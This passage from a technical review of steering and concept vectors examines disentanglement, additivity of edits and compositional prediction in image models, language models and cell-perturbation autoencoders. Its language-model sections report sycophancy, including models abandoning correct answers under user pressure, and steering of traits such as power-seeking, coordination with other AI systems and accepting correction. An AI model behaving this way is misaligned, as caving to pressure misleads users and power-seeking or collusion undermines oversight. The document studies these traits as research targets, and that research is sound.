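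Orthogonalising the plain vectors doesn't clean them, even with a correct inner product. Suppose δ_A and δ_B are perpendicular and equally long under that inner product. Orthogonalising the plain v_A against the plain v_B still gives a multiple of δ_A − 0.6δ_B, which contains δ_B. Clean vectors would already be perpendicular, so orthogonalising them would change nothing.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that a space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions. For example, no inner product can make three concepts mutually perpendicular in a plane, even if they vary independently. Language models probably represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, so the objection is serious for a geometry meant to cover all concepts at once, but less serious for a researcher who wants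 to separate two.

### Training concept vectors to be perpendicular

Image researchers often call these directions concept activation vectors, and use them both for editing and for testing how sensitive a classifier is to a concept. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) warns that if the vector for one concept also encodes another, the test result combines the model's sensitivity to both.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, adjust all the vectors together. They minimise

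L = L_fit + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the concept vectors, so for vectors of length 1 the entries of CCᵀ are the cosines between pairs of vectors. I is the identity matrix, and the second term is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. L_fit measures how well each vector accounts for the difference between inputs with and without its concept. With L_fit alone, the solution points along the plain difference of means, so it contains βδ_B.

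Adjusting both vectors can work better than projecting one out of the other. In the 80/20 example with perpendicular shifts, rotating v_A and v_B by equal angles until they are perpendicular gives an A edit that adds 12% of B and a B edit that removes 27% of A. Both edits still change the other factor, but by less than the plain vectors, which add 60% of it. This improvement depends on the true shifts being close to perpendicular.

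Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers, using CelebA's 40 attributes and artificial birds whose beak type predicted their tail type 70% of the time. Within 300 training passes, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular, and their average AUROC for detecting the concepts fell only slightly. Detection improved most for pale skin and worsened most for "Young". When they trained vectors from scratch, values of α between 0.0001 and 1 gave perpendicular vectors and good detection, but much larger values made detection far worse.

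These scores are weak evidence of separation, because the training objective rewards perpendicular vectors and photographs with the usual correlations can't show whether a vector detects a concept through its correlate. The edits are more informative. In a diffusion autoencoder, which can rebuild a face from an edited representation, the plain necktie vector added moustaches and glasses to the example faces as well as a tie, while the adjusted vector added mainly the tie.

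The most direct test used artificial marks. The researchers put a timestamp on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a hair-colour classifier would learn to use it. They also added a white box to half of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without, which makes β 0.4. They then removed the timestamp direction from the trained classifier's representations. Using the plain vector raised accuracy slightly on photographs that all had a timestamp but clearly lowered it on photographs with no marks. With the adjusted vector, the classifier did well on both. Perpendicular directions are a plausible assumption here because a timestamp and a box have little in common visually, but the assumption would be less plausible for a beard and a moustache.

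### Side effects of image edits

In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) compared 16 ways of finding concept vectors in three frozen image networks. In CelebA, the task was to predict "Male" and the concepts were the other 39 attributes. They usually fitted each vector on 500 images with the concept and 500 without, which balances the concept but not the attributes correlated with it. They then projected the vector out of images that lacked the concept and measured the loss of task accuracy, which they call collateral damage. A perfect edit would cause none, because these images contain nothing to remove.

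They also used pairs of pictures that were identical except for a faint text watermark, such as "husky" on a photograph of a cat. For these, they measured how much of the accuracy lost to the watermark was still missing after the edit:

| Vector | Highest cosine with another concept, CelebA | Collateral damage, CelebA | Loss remaining, "husky" on cats | Loss remaining, "church" on goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
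| Linear SVM | 0.17 | 0.02 points | 39% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 0.30 | 0.35 points | 49% | 66% |
| Difference of means | 0.82 | 15.3 points | 11% | 19% |
| AurA on a sparse autoencoder | 1.00 | 0.01 points | 24% | 66% |

The CelebA results come from the network DINOv2 and the watermark results from SigLIP. AurA weights each component by how well it detects the concept on its own.

The difference of means did by far the most damage on CelebA, probably because many of the 39 attributes are associated with "Male". By the formula δ_A + βδ_B, their difference-of-means vectors then contain some of the gender direction, and projecting them out deletes information that the task needs. The ordering was the same on skin-lesion photographs, where the loss was 9.0 points with the difference of means and 1.6 with the SVM, although the uncertainty was large.

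The ranking reversed on the watermarks. Within exact pairs, β is zero for everything except the watermark, so the difference of means estimates the watermark's average effect. The SVM is fitted only to separate the two sets of images, so its direction may miss much of what the watermark changes. The two tests also used different networks and kinds of concept, so the pairing may not explain the whole reversal. A single direction was not enough for some changes. When the researchers replaced the watermark with noise, removing the difference of means left 96% of the loss in place, and when they replaced it with blur resembling frosted glass, 91% remained.

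Low collateral damage doesn't prove that an edit is selective. The autoencoder version of AurA caused almost no collateral damage on CelebA, yet its vectors for different concepts were nearly identical. It may have removed something that the gender classifier did not use. An edit that did nothing would also cause no damage, and CelebA has no matched photographs to check whether the concept is gone. Zaigrajew and colleagues also found that a vector's accuracy at detecting its concept did not predict its side effects.

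### Contrast pairs

White used matched pairs to handle an unlabelled correlate. CelebA labels blurry photographs, but subtracting the vector computed from that label brightened images as well as sharpening them. He concluded that annotators had labelled darker photographs as blurry more often. CelebA has no brightness label, so he couldn't balance the data. Instead, he blurred a large set of photographs with a filter and subtracted the average representation of the originals from that of the blurred copies. Subtracting the resulting vector sharpened the test images without brightening them.

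Written pairs can also contain correlations. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) edit images by adding a vector to the representation of an image generator's text prompt. They ask a language model to write the pairs. If the pairs for age contrast "a young woman" with "an old man", the vector changes gender as well. In such pairs β is 1, so no later calculation can separate the two shifts. The researchers ask for balanced pairs such as "a young person" and "an old person", and average only the representations of the words for age. Their example images show less change in gender, but they introduced the balanced pairs and the selective averaging together, so the images don't show how much each contributed.

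Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute Token Arithmetic*, combine a pair of prompts with a single reference image. For an image of a fat cat, the prompts might be "A cat" and "A fat cat". With the generator frozen, a small added network learns one vector for each prompt, such that adding the vector makes the generator reproduce the reference image. Let φ be the image's position in the space of prompt representations, and let μ_cat and μ_fat cat be the average positions for the two prompts. The ideal vectors are φ − μ_cat and φ − μ_fat cat. Subtracting the second from the first cancels φ:

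(φ − μ_cat) − (φ − μ_fat cat) = μ_fat cat − μ_cat

The result is a difference of means. The subtraction removes details specific to the single reference image but keeps whatever the generator associates with fat cats in general. If the generator's fat cats are more often indoors, the ideal vector also includes a shift towards indoor settings.

The researchers compared these vectors with the plain difference between the two prompts' word representations on 52 editing examples, which a vision-language model scored. The vectors raised the score for making the requested change from 5.05 to 5.37, and the score for leaving a second attribute alone from 5.30 to 5.46. In a separate study, 30 participants chose the method for matching the requested attribute 43% of the time, compared with 27% for the next-best editor. Very strong edits produced visible faults, and changes of overall colour often failed.

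The gain in selectivity is small, and Yang and colleagues give no margin of error for it. They also didn't vary how often two attributes occur together, so the experiments don't show whether the method still isolates an attribute when the generator has learned a strong association between it and another.

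## Do separately learned edits add up?

Someone who has one edit vector for sentiment and another for tense can add both to a representation and hope that the output changes in both ways. To test this, researchers run the model on the same input four times: without an edit, with edit A, with edit B, and with both. Let Δ(A), Δ(B) and Δ(A, B) be the changes in some output relative to the unedited run. The edits are additive for that output if

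Δ(A, B) = Δ(A) + Δ(B)

The output is usually the log-odds of a factor, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the factor's probability according to the model or a probe. Changes in probability can't keep adding, because no probability exceeds 100%. If p starts at 50% and two edits each raise the log-odds by 2, either edit alone raises p to 88%, a gain of 38 points. Adding both gains to the original 50% would give 126%, whereas adding the log-odds gives 4, which corresponds to 98%.

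### Additive edits can still have side effects

An additive pair of edits need not be selective. In this example the effects add perfectly, but each edit changes both factors:

| Edit | Change in log-odds for A | Change in log-odds for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 |
| B | +1 | +2 |
| Both | +3 | +3 |

Two edits can also be selective without being additive. For example, edit A alone might change the two log-odds by +2 and 0, and edit B alone by 0 and +2, while both together change them by +1 and +1 instead of +2 and +2.

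When the output is a linear function of the representation, additivity holds for any two vectors at all. If the score is s(h) = w·h + c, then

s(h + v_A + v_B) − s(h) = w·v_A + w·v_B

If the output score s is a linear function of the activation h, the effects of adding two vectors v_A and v_B sum exactly, even if the vectors are random or are differences of means that contain 60% of the wrong factor. Additivity therefore depends on the layers between the edit and the output, and does not show whether each vector isolates its intended factor. If s is curved, the leading departure from additivity is v_AᵀHv_B, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of s at h. Halving both edits reduces this term to a quarter but the separate effects only to about half, so weak edits look additive in almost any smooth network.

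Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, report scores that follow the same pattern. They wanted a chatbot for therapy that is warm without being sycophantic, meaning that it doesn't simply agree with the user. They subtracted a sycophancy vector, added a warmth vector, and then did both:

| Edit | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
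| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, predicted by adding the changes | 45.5% | 31.0% |
| Both, measured | 51.5% | 30.0% |

The prediction for warmth is within a point of the measured score, and the prediction for sycophancy is off by six points. But the edit against sycophancy also lowered warmth by 35 points, and the warmth edit restored only a few of them.

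### Four labelled factors in two language models

Mueller and colleagues tested additivity and selectivity on the same edits. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar, using its random choices as labels. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (present or past), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). To correlate two values, such as positive sentiment and science, they repeated sentences that had both. They trained probes and sparse autoencoders on the representations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The language models stayed frozen, so the correlation could affect only the probes and autoencoders.

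The researchers measured how well these methods found the factors by taking the autoencoder latent (or probe output) that correlated most strongly with each value and averaging these correlations. Probes' scores were steady until the correlation in the training data reached 0.5 and then declined, but they stayed above the autoencoders' scores until it reached about 0.9. One type of autoencoder, trained on the differences between the representations of paired sentences, kept a steady average even at a correlation of 1. The average alone is weak evidence of separation because the two correlated values, science (one of four domains) and positive (one of three sentiments), make up only about 15% of it.

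Most latents tracked a single factor, but each factor was spread over several latents. Probes generally needed about ten latents to reach their best accuracy.

The researchers then edited the latent that best matched each value. They set it to a multiple of its highest activity in the training data, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure the change in log-odds for every value of every factor. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target by the sum of the changes in all values of the other factors, ignoring signs. For additivity, which they call disjointness, they edited two latents together and compared the change in the target with the sum of the separate changes:

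| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Mean selectivity, Pythia | Mean selectivity, Gemma | R² of sum and joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Fixed number of active latents (Top-K) | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Fixed number of active latents (Top-K) | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Trained on paired differences | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
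| Trained on paired differences | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

A selectivity of 1 means that the target changed as much as all the other factors' values combined. An edit to voice can change nine of these other values, so a score of 0.25 means that they changed, on average, 44% as much as the target. Some latents scored much higher than average, and the best scored 1.29.

Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased mean selectivity in four of the six comparisons, so correlated training data for the autoencoder can't be the main cause of the side effects. The frozen language model may link the factors, or the researchers may have edited the wrong latents. Mueller and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues, who found that the latents that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output.

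### What an R² near 1 can hide

In these experiments, the two edits add exactly at the layer where they are made, because the autoencoder's decoder adds each latent's direction separately. The R² therefore tests only whether later layers keep the effects separate.

R² also combines the effect of the target's own edit with the side effect of the other edit, and these can differ greatly in size. Mueller and colleagues used five edit strengths from 0.1 to 5. The target's own edit has a much larger effect at strength 5 than at 0.1, whether or not the two edits' effects add up. Suppose that edit A raises the log-odds for A by 2 times the strength, and that edit B alone lowers them by 0.2 times the strength. Suppose also that B's side effect disappears completely when both edits are present. At strength 5, the sum predicts a change of 9 and the actual change is 10. Over the five strengths, R² is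 still 0.98, even though the sum subtracts a side effect that doesn't occur at any of them.

If B's side effect were half as large as A's main effect, the same failure would reduce R² to 0.51. The side effects in this study were often large, so an R² near 1 makes a complete failure unlikely. But this holds only if R² measures how far the predicted values are from the actual ones. If it is a squared correlation, it would be 1 in both examples, because the predicted and actual changes stay proportional.

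A more sensitive test subtracts the target's own effect and compares Δ(A, B) − Δ(A) with Δ(B), separately at each strength. In the example, Δ(A, B) − Δ(A) is zero but Δ(B) is not, so the failure is obvious. Strong edits are the most informative because the interaction term grows with the square of the strength.

### Unequal lengths and opposing directions

Researchers who steer chatbots usually want to combine behaviours, such as caution and brevity. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured two properties of edit vectors that can make plain sums go wrong, their relative lengths and the angles between them. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the longest personality vector at layer 7 was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. The ratio was smaller deeper in the network (1.4 at layer 14, 1.6 at layer 21), and a different trait could have the longest vector. At layer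 14, the vectors for concise and expert tones were partly opposed (cosine −0.45), while those for casual and empathetic tones were partly aligned (cosine 0.46).

If two edit vectors had lengths of 1 and 2.8 and a cosine of −0.45, their sum would have a component of 1 + 2.8 × (−0.45) = −0.26 along the shorter vector. Adding both edits would move the representation slightly away from the shorter vector's trait, as measured along that direction.

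A sum that points away from one of its edits isn't always a mistake. Suppose the additive model holds, with δ_A = (2, 0) and δ_B = (−3, 3). Their sum, (−1, 3), points away from δ_A but is exactly the shift that inputs with both factors have. Rescaling the vectors to equal length, or rotating them apart, would change the sum so that it no longer matched this shift. Lengths and angles can suggest that a sum may fail, but confirming it requires checking the model's output.

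ORBIT replaces the sum with a rotation. For each trait it takes the difference of means and the main direction in which the differences between matched pairs vary. It combines these directions for all the chosen traits into one subspace. For each new token, it then measures how far the representation h extends along each trait's unit vector b_k, and uses only the traits that the token opposes:

g_k = max(0, −h·b_k)

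The weighted sum of the g_kb_k gives a target direction t. ORBIT rotates the part of h inside the subspace towards t without changing its length, and leaves the rest of h unchanged. For example, if two traits have perpendicular vectors and the representation is at (−3, −4) along them, the weights are 3 and 4, t is (0.6, 0.8), and the new position is (3, 4). A token that already agrees with every trait is unchanged. An optional step adds a small vector for tokens on which the rotation alone would have little effect.

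ORBIT gives up additivity to keep the representation at its usual length. Because that length is fixed, moving the representation further along one trait leaves less of the length for the others.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested combinations of up to three traits, drawn from five conversational tones and five personality traits, in three language models. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the answers. Their main score is the geometric mean of the sizes of the changes, made negative if any trait fails to improve. Gains of 4 and 1 points give a score of 2, while a gain of 4 and a loss of 1 give −2. They report that ORBIT gave stronger and more balanced control than plain sums in all three models and kept the text more coherent. These scores rise when the requested traits improve and don't fall when other traits change, so they don't measure selectivity.

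### Trait expression against coherence

Other ways of combining vectors have had less success. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, worked with writing styles such as rhetorical questions, archaic language and emojis. They tuned the layer and strength of each vector separately, then applied pairs of vectors to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model scored how strongly each style appeared and how coherent the text was, both from 0 to 100. A single edit scored about 76 for expression in Qwen and 72 in Llama. With two edits, the average over both styles was much lower:

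| Method | Expression, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Expression, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalise, then add | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Apply at different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Average unit vectors, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Average unit vectors, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

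Expression fell by 15.7 to 40.1 points. The researchers treated text with a coherence below 75 as somewhat incoherent, and only the unit-vector methods stayed above 75.

Differences in strength explain some of this. Averaging two tuned vectors halves the strength of each, so expression should fall even if the effects add perfectly. The first two methods apply both vectors at or near full strength, and the combined edit seems to be too strong for the model to handle. The comparison also provides little evidence about orthogonalising, because Subbiah and colleagues orthogonalised the vectors only when both had been tuned to the same layer. Otherwise they applied each vector at its own layer, which is the method in the second row.

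The problem grew with the number of edits. On summaries and emails with four requested styles, most methods averaged zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2. Coherence rose under the unit-vector methods, as expected, since the total strength was fixed and each of four vectors received half as much as each of two.

Even single edits did not always carry over to new tasks. Subbiah and colleagues extracted the vectors from answers to short questions, and many worked less well on summaries and emails. Second-person narration and headings transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. The two kinds of task were scored by different judges on different scales, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

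### Setting a trait instead of pushing it

An ordinary edit pushes every representation by the same amount. Ogasawara and colleagues instead set its position along a direction. If u is the edit direction, scaled to length 1, and t is the target position, the edit is

x′ = x + (t − u·x)u

Setting the position along a direction twice has the same result as setting it once. But when two directions overlap, setting the position along one changes the position along the other. Let u₁ be (1, 0) and u₂ be (0.8, 0.6), and suppose we want a position of 1 along u₁ and −1 along u₂. Starting from (0, 0), setting u₁ moves the representation to (1, 0). Setting u₂ then moves it to (−0.44, −1.08), so its position along u₁ is −0.44, on the wrong side of zero. In the opposite order, the position along u₂ ends up wrong instead.

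Their solution is to describe the representation in coordinates that belong to the edit vectors. They write

x = r + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂

where r is perpendicular to both vectors. Changing z₁ leaves z₂ and r alone, so the order no longer matters. They prove this for any number of linearly independent vectors, along with the fact that any combination of coordinates is reachable.

The theorem applies only to coordinates, not to behaviour. Adding 1 to z₁ adds u₁ to x, as an ordinary edit does, so the new coordinates can't reduce the side effects of adding a vector. In the 80/20 example, increasing the coordinate of the plain vector for A still adds 60% of B. Yet in the therapy example, an additive version of the method left warmth at 42.0%, compared with 30.0% for the plain sum. The scores would have been identical if both had added the same amounts of the same vectors, so the gain probably comes from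 a difference in strength. The version that sets the coordinates left warmth at 43.0%, still 18.5 points below its level without any edit. Sycophancy was 51.5% in all three cases.

Larger tests used Llama 2 7B and multiple-choice questions about traits such as seeking power, coordinating with other AI systems and accepting correction. The score is the difference between the model's raw outputs for the answer that shows the trait and the answer that doesn't. The figures below are averages for pairs of traits whose vectors had cosines of 0.62 to 0.87. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of one trait's score as the strength of the other edit varies, so lower is better. Range is how far the trait's own edit can move its score while the other trait is at one end of its scale, so higher is better:

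| Method | Sensitivity | Range, other trait low | Range, other trait high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push both | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Set one after the other | 0.98 for the trait set first, 0.36 for the last | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Set both in joint coordinates | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

Most of the improvement comes from setting the position instead of pushing. The joint coordinates treat the two traits equally, but their sensitivity is 0.83, compared with an average of 0.67 across first and second place in the sequence. They also gave slightly worse results than setting each trait in turn when Ogasawara and colleagues edited Llama 3.1 8B for truthfulness, toxicity and bias at once. Without edits, scores on the three tests were 63.0%, 89.0% and 59.5%. They rose to 84.0%, 96.0% and 72.0% after setting each trait in turn, and to 78.5%, 95.0% and 69.5% with joint coordinates. Pushing all three traits lowered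 every score.

### Yielding to pressure and responding to evidence

Some behaviours are so closely related that suppressing one is likely to damage the other. A chatbot should keep a correct answer when a user merely insists that it is wrong, but change a wrong answer when given good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured these two behaviours separately in four language models. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure, averaged over four datasets, and corrected 60.7% of its wrong answers when given evidence. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 17.1% and 53.7%.

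Training against one behaviour often weakened the other. On a fact-checking dataset, training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure reduced yielding by 32.9 percentage points but also reduced its response to evidence by 53.7 points. In such training data, the right reaction to every follow-up message is to keep the answer. Adding examples with evidence breaks this association. On the same dataset, the combined training reduced yielding by 26.4 points and slightly improved the response to evidence. In seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, however, it failed to improve both behaviours together.

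To look for a cause inside the models, Ma and colleagues computed an edit vector for each behaviour by averaging the shift in the representation when a message with pressure, or one with evidence, followed the question. The two vectors had a cosine of around 0.6 in most layers, and the averages for each combination of model and dataset ranged from 0.40 to 0.84. The researchers see this as evidence of a shared mechanism. But they measured both shifts from a baseline with no follow-up message, so both vectors also contain whatever changes when any message arrives. Using a neutral message as the baseline would remove that common part.

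They then orthogonalised each vector against the other and tried the edits on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They counted a setting as selective if yielding did not increase and the response to evidence improved, both when the evidence came as a reference note and when the user presented it as their own view. The number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10 out of 36:

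| Model | Selective settings, original vectors | Selective settings, orthogonalised | Best setting: change in yielding | Best setting: change in response to evidence (note, user) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 1 | −9.4 | +4.5, +1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 3 | −4.4 | +1.3, +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3 | 5 | −10.3 | +6.2, +9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 1 | 0.0 | +1.3, +1.3 |

The changes are in percentage points. The best result overall, from Gemma, used the original vectors. The definition of a selective setting does not require a minimum change, so a gain of 1.3 points counts as much as one of 9.9.

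There is also a geometric reason to expect little from this repair. Let y and u be the two directions, each of length 1, with cosine c. Orthogonalising each against the original version of the other gives y − cu and u − cy, and these have a cosine of −c, so they are not perpendicular to each other. If we subtract the yielding vector and add the evidence vector in equal amounts, the result is

−(y − cu) + (u − cy) = (1 + c)(u − y)

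This is the same direction as the plain edit u − y. If c is 0.6 and we scale both orthogonalised vectors back to length 1, the combined edit is exactly twice as strong as the plain one. Any benefit of orthogonalising for such a joint edit must come from the extra strength. Orthogonalising does change the direction when only one of the two vectors is used.

### Edits estimated in other contexts

If two factors contribute separately to a representation, an edit for one should work even at values of the other that weren't used to estimate the edit. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested this with computer programs. The factors were the function a program computes, its programming language, and its strategy (recursion or iteration).

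The researchers needed a place in the model that holds all this information. Each prompt described a program and ended with a suffix that was the same for every task. After the model had read the whole prompt, they blocked its access to the description, so it had to write the program from what it had stored at the suffix. They screened 26 language models this way on 310 tasks. The models best at programming could still write many of the programs.

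For a change from function f to function f*, the edit is

Δ = average over languages λ of [Z(f*, λ) − Z(f, λ)]

Here Z is the average stored state at the suffix for prompts with that function and language. Each language is equally common on both sides, so its contribution cancels, as with matched pairs. The researchers left out the language of the program they would edit. They estimated language edits the same way, from other functions.

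The researchers ran three kinds of test. In transport, an edit changes one function into another while the language stays the same. In installation, the prompt doesn't specify a function and the edit supplies it. In composition, the prompt specifies neither factor, and the researchers add separately estimated function and language edits. To succeed, a program had to pass six unit tests and show the intended factor. Each condition had 36 trials, or 72 when strategy was involved. Python was never the target because the models use it by default.

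In three large transformer models and a recurrent network, edits learned from other languages had most of the effect of edits learned from the target language. Combining a function edit with a language edit also worked well, but adding a third edit for strategy was much harder. The same procedure failed in Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code, so it doesn't work in every network.

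Christensen and colleagues got clearer results from a small artificial version. They trained transformers on sequences of symbols from three "functions", each written in eight "languages". A model that could attend only to the last eight tokens passed the composition test in 99% of trials. A model with unrestricted attention predicted the sequences equally well but passed in only 9%. Even with its own prompt, it succeeded in only 8% of trials once it lost access to the description, so it had stored little at the suffix. An edit can therefore fail because it targets the wrong place, even if the factors are separate where the information is stored. As controls, the researchers used edits in random directions and edits towards the wrong value.

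Another experiment measured how much the suffix limits the result in large models. The researchers gave a model one example program, then copied the state at the suffix into a prompt without the example. Gemma-4-31B then wrote a correct program in 32 of 40 trials. With its original prompt, it succeeded in 31 trials when it couldn't look back at the example and 40 when it could. Qwen3.6-27B's corresponding scores were 18, 18 and 40. Copying the state therefore lost almost nothing beyond what was lost by blocking access to the example. When Gemma could look back at the example, it nearly always repeated it word for word, but none of its programs from the copied state were identical to the example, so the state was not simply a stored copy.

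The success of the main test depends partly on its design. Christensen and colleagues chose functions that the models could already write without access to the description. They also described each function in the same words in the prompts that produced the edit and the prompts that received it. They acknowledge that this shared wording probably raised the success rate. An edit might carry some of the wording along with the function.

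The factors are not perfectly separate either. When the researchers applied an iteration edit from Haskell to a Java prompt, the model wrote valid Java, but its style was closer to Haskell than that of the loop it wrote when asked directly for iteration. In the additive model, this means the combination of strategy and language adds an extra shift γ. Averaging the edit over many languages removes the part specific to Haskell but can't add the part specific to Java, which would explain why strategy edits worked better when they came from the target language.

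### Adding whole faces

Some sums fail because the vectors being added are not edits. In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra weights that make an image generator draw one particular person. They trained an autoencoder to convert each adapter of 99,648 numbers into a code and back, then combined the codes of two people. The midpoint (z_A + z_B)/2 produced a clean blend of the two faces. The plain sum z_A + z_B produced an overloaded image, the only clear failure among the combinations they tried.

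A likely reason is that a code is a position and not a change. Write each code as the average code μ plus a person's own departure from it, so that z_A = μ + d_A and z_B = μ + d_B. Then

z_A + z_B = 2μ + d_A + d_B

The sum z_A + z_B contains the average face, μ, twice. The midpoint contains it once but halves each departure from it, whereas z_A + z_B − μ keeps both departures at full strength. Edit vectors don't double-count μ because each is a difference between two averages, in which μ cancels.

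This can't be the whole explanation. The combination z_A + 2z_B contains μ three times, but Grävinghoff and colleagues describe the result as a sensible face that looks more like the second person. They judged all of these images by eye and did not report testing the corrected sum.

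## Can added edits predict combinations that were never observed?

Biologists can make two changes to the same cells, measure the result, and compare it number by number with a prediction based on each change alone. This is a stricter check than adding two people's faces allows, because no photograph can show what the sum should look like.

Researchers measure gene expression, the amount of RNA that a cell contains from each of its genes, as a vector with thousands of entries. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the cell, such as a drug or a molecular tool that switches one gene on or off. Each perturbation is a factor that is present or absent. Here "cell" means a biological cell, and "combination" means a set of factor values. Sequencing a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell with and without a perturbation. Instead, they compare averages over many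 cells.

Nobody can measure every combination. Norman, Horlbeck and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring genetic interaction manifolds constructed from rich single-cell phenotypes*, point out that the roughly 10,000 genes active in a human cell form about 50 million pairs. They worked with K562 cells, which come from a human leukaemia, and used a form of the CRISPR system that switches genes on. They measured 132 pairs, and each gene alone, in about 110,000 cells. For each pair they fitted two coefficients:

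Δ(A, B) = c₁Δ(A) + c₂Δ(B) + error

Each Δ is the change in average expression from unperturbed cells. If the effects simply add, both coefficients are 1. Three pairs show how they can differ:

| Genes switched on | c₁ | c₂ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLF1 and CEBPA | 0.19 | 0.72 | One effect largely masks the other |
| PTPN12 and SNAI1 | 0.60 | 0.57 | Each weakens the other |
| CBL and CNN1 | 1.24 | 0.80 | Synergy |

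The fit explained 71% of the variation on average, but this doesn't measure how well it predicts unseen pairs, because Norman and colleagues had to measure each pair to fit its coefficients. The label "synergy" can also be misleading for CBL and CNN1. They cause similar changes on their own, so coefficients that sum to 2.04 imply a combined change about as large as plain addition predicts.

### Adding a vector to a cell's code

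Lotfollahi, Wolf and Theis published scGen in 2019. It applies White's smile arithmetic to cells, using a variational autoencoder trained on both untreated and treated cells. The average shift between the two conditions in the autoencoder's code is a vector δ. To predict how an untreated cell would respond, scGen encodes it, adds δ and decodes the result, a step that *Adaptive resampling for improved machine learning in imbalanced single-cell datasets* writes as

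z_p = z_c + δ

Here z_c is the code of the untreated cell and z_p is the predicted code after treatment. The usual task is to predict one missing combination of treatment and cell type. For example, a researcher might have treated and untreated cells of one type but only untreated cells of another. Combining several perturbations was still a goal for later versions of scGen, according to the Technical University of Munich's announcement *Machine learning-based software scGen predicts cell behavior*.

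The decoder is non-linear, so adding vectors in the code doesn't necessarily add their effects on measured expression. Suppose the code is a single number, 1 for an untreated cell, and each of two perturbations adds 1 to it. A decoder that squares the code gives an expression of 1 without perturbations, 4 with either one and 9 with both. Adding the two separate changes in expression would give only 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, so this decoder predicts an interaction.

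But a decoder that multiplies the code by 3 and subtracts 2 also gives 1 and 4, and it gives 7 for both perturbations together. Both decoders fit the measurements of single perturbations equally well. Choosing between them requires either measurements of some combinations or a good reason to prefer one kind of decoder.

### The compositional perturbation autoencoder

Lotfollahi, Klimovskaia Susmelj and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting cellular responses to complex perturbations in high‐throughput screens*, extended the idea to combinations. Their compositional perturbation autoencoder (CPA) splits a cell's code into a basal state, which should contain nothing about the perturbation or the cell type, and a learned vector for each known factor:

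z = z_basal + f_A(d_A)v_A + f_B(d_B)v_B + u_type

The vectors v_A and v_B stand for the perturbations, and u_type stands for the cell type. The curves f_A and f_B convert a dose d into a strength, which is zero when the dose is zero.

During training, the encoder turns a cell's expression into a basal state. Adversary networks are trained to predict the perturbation and the cell type from that state. The model then adds the vectors for the cell's actual perturbation and type to the basal state, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the original expression from the sum. Training alternates between updating the adversaries and updating the rest of the model, with the same opposing objectives as in gradient reversal.

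Without the adversaries, the decoder could get information about a perturbation from the basal state and not use the perturbation's vector. Exchanging the vector would then change nothing. To predict a new combination, a researcher encodes an unperturbed cell, adds the vectors for A and B to its basal state, and decodes the sum. CPA is trained only to reconstruct cells with their own labels, so its training includes no correct answers for such exchanges.

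Lotfollahi and colleagues checked the basal state on blood cells treated with interferon, an immune signal. They trained one model with labels for treatment only and another with labels for both treatment and cell type. When they decoded the basal states of B cells without adding any vectors, only the first model still produced high levels of two genes typical of B cells. The adversary should produce this difference, but two genes aren't enough to show that all information about cell type is gone.

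### A baseline that halves the effects

To test CPA on new combinations, Lotfollahi and colleagues measured 32 drug treatments, including pairs, in lung cancer cells and held out five pairs. CPA beat both baselines. It reached an R² of 0.81 for panobinostat with alvespimycin, even though cells given that pair resembled no others in the data. CPA did worse on the same pair in another test, which held out all nine combinations containing panobinostat. Its R² in that test was about 0.3 on the genes that changed most.

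The "linear" baseline in these tests is the average of the two single-perturbation profiles, which is not the same as adding their effects. Take a gene whose log expression is 1 in untreated cells, 3 with perturbation A and 2 with perturbation B:

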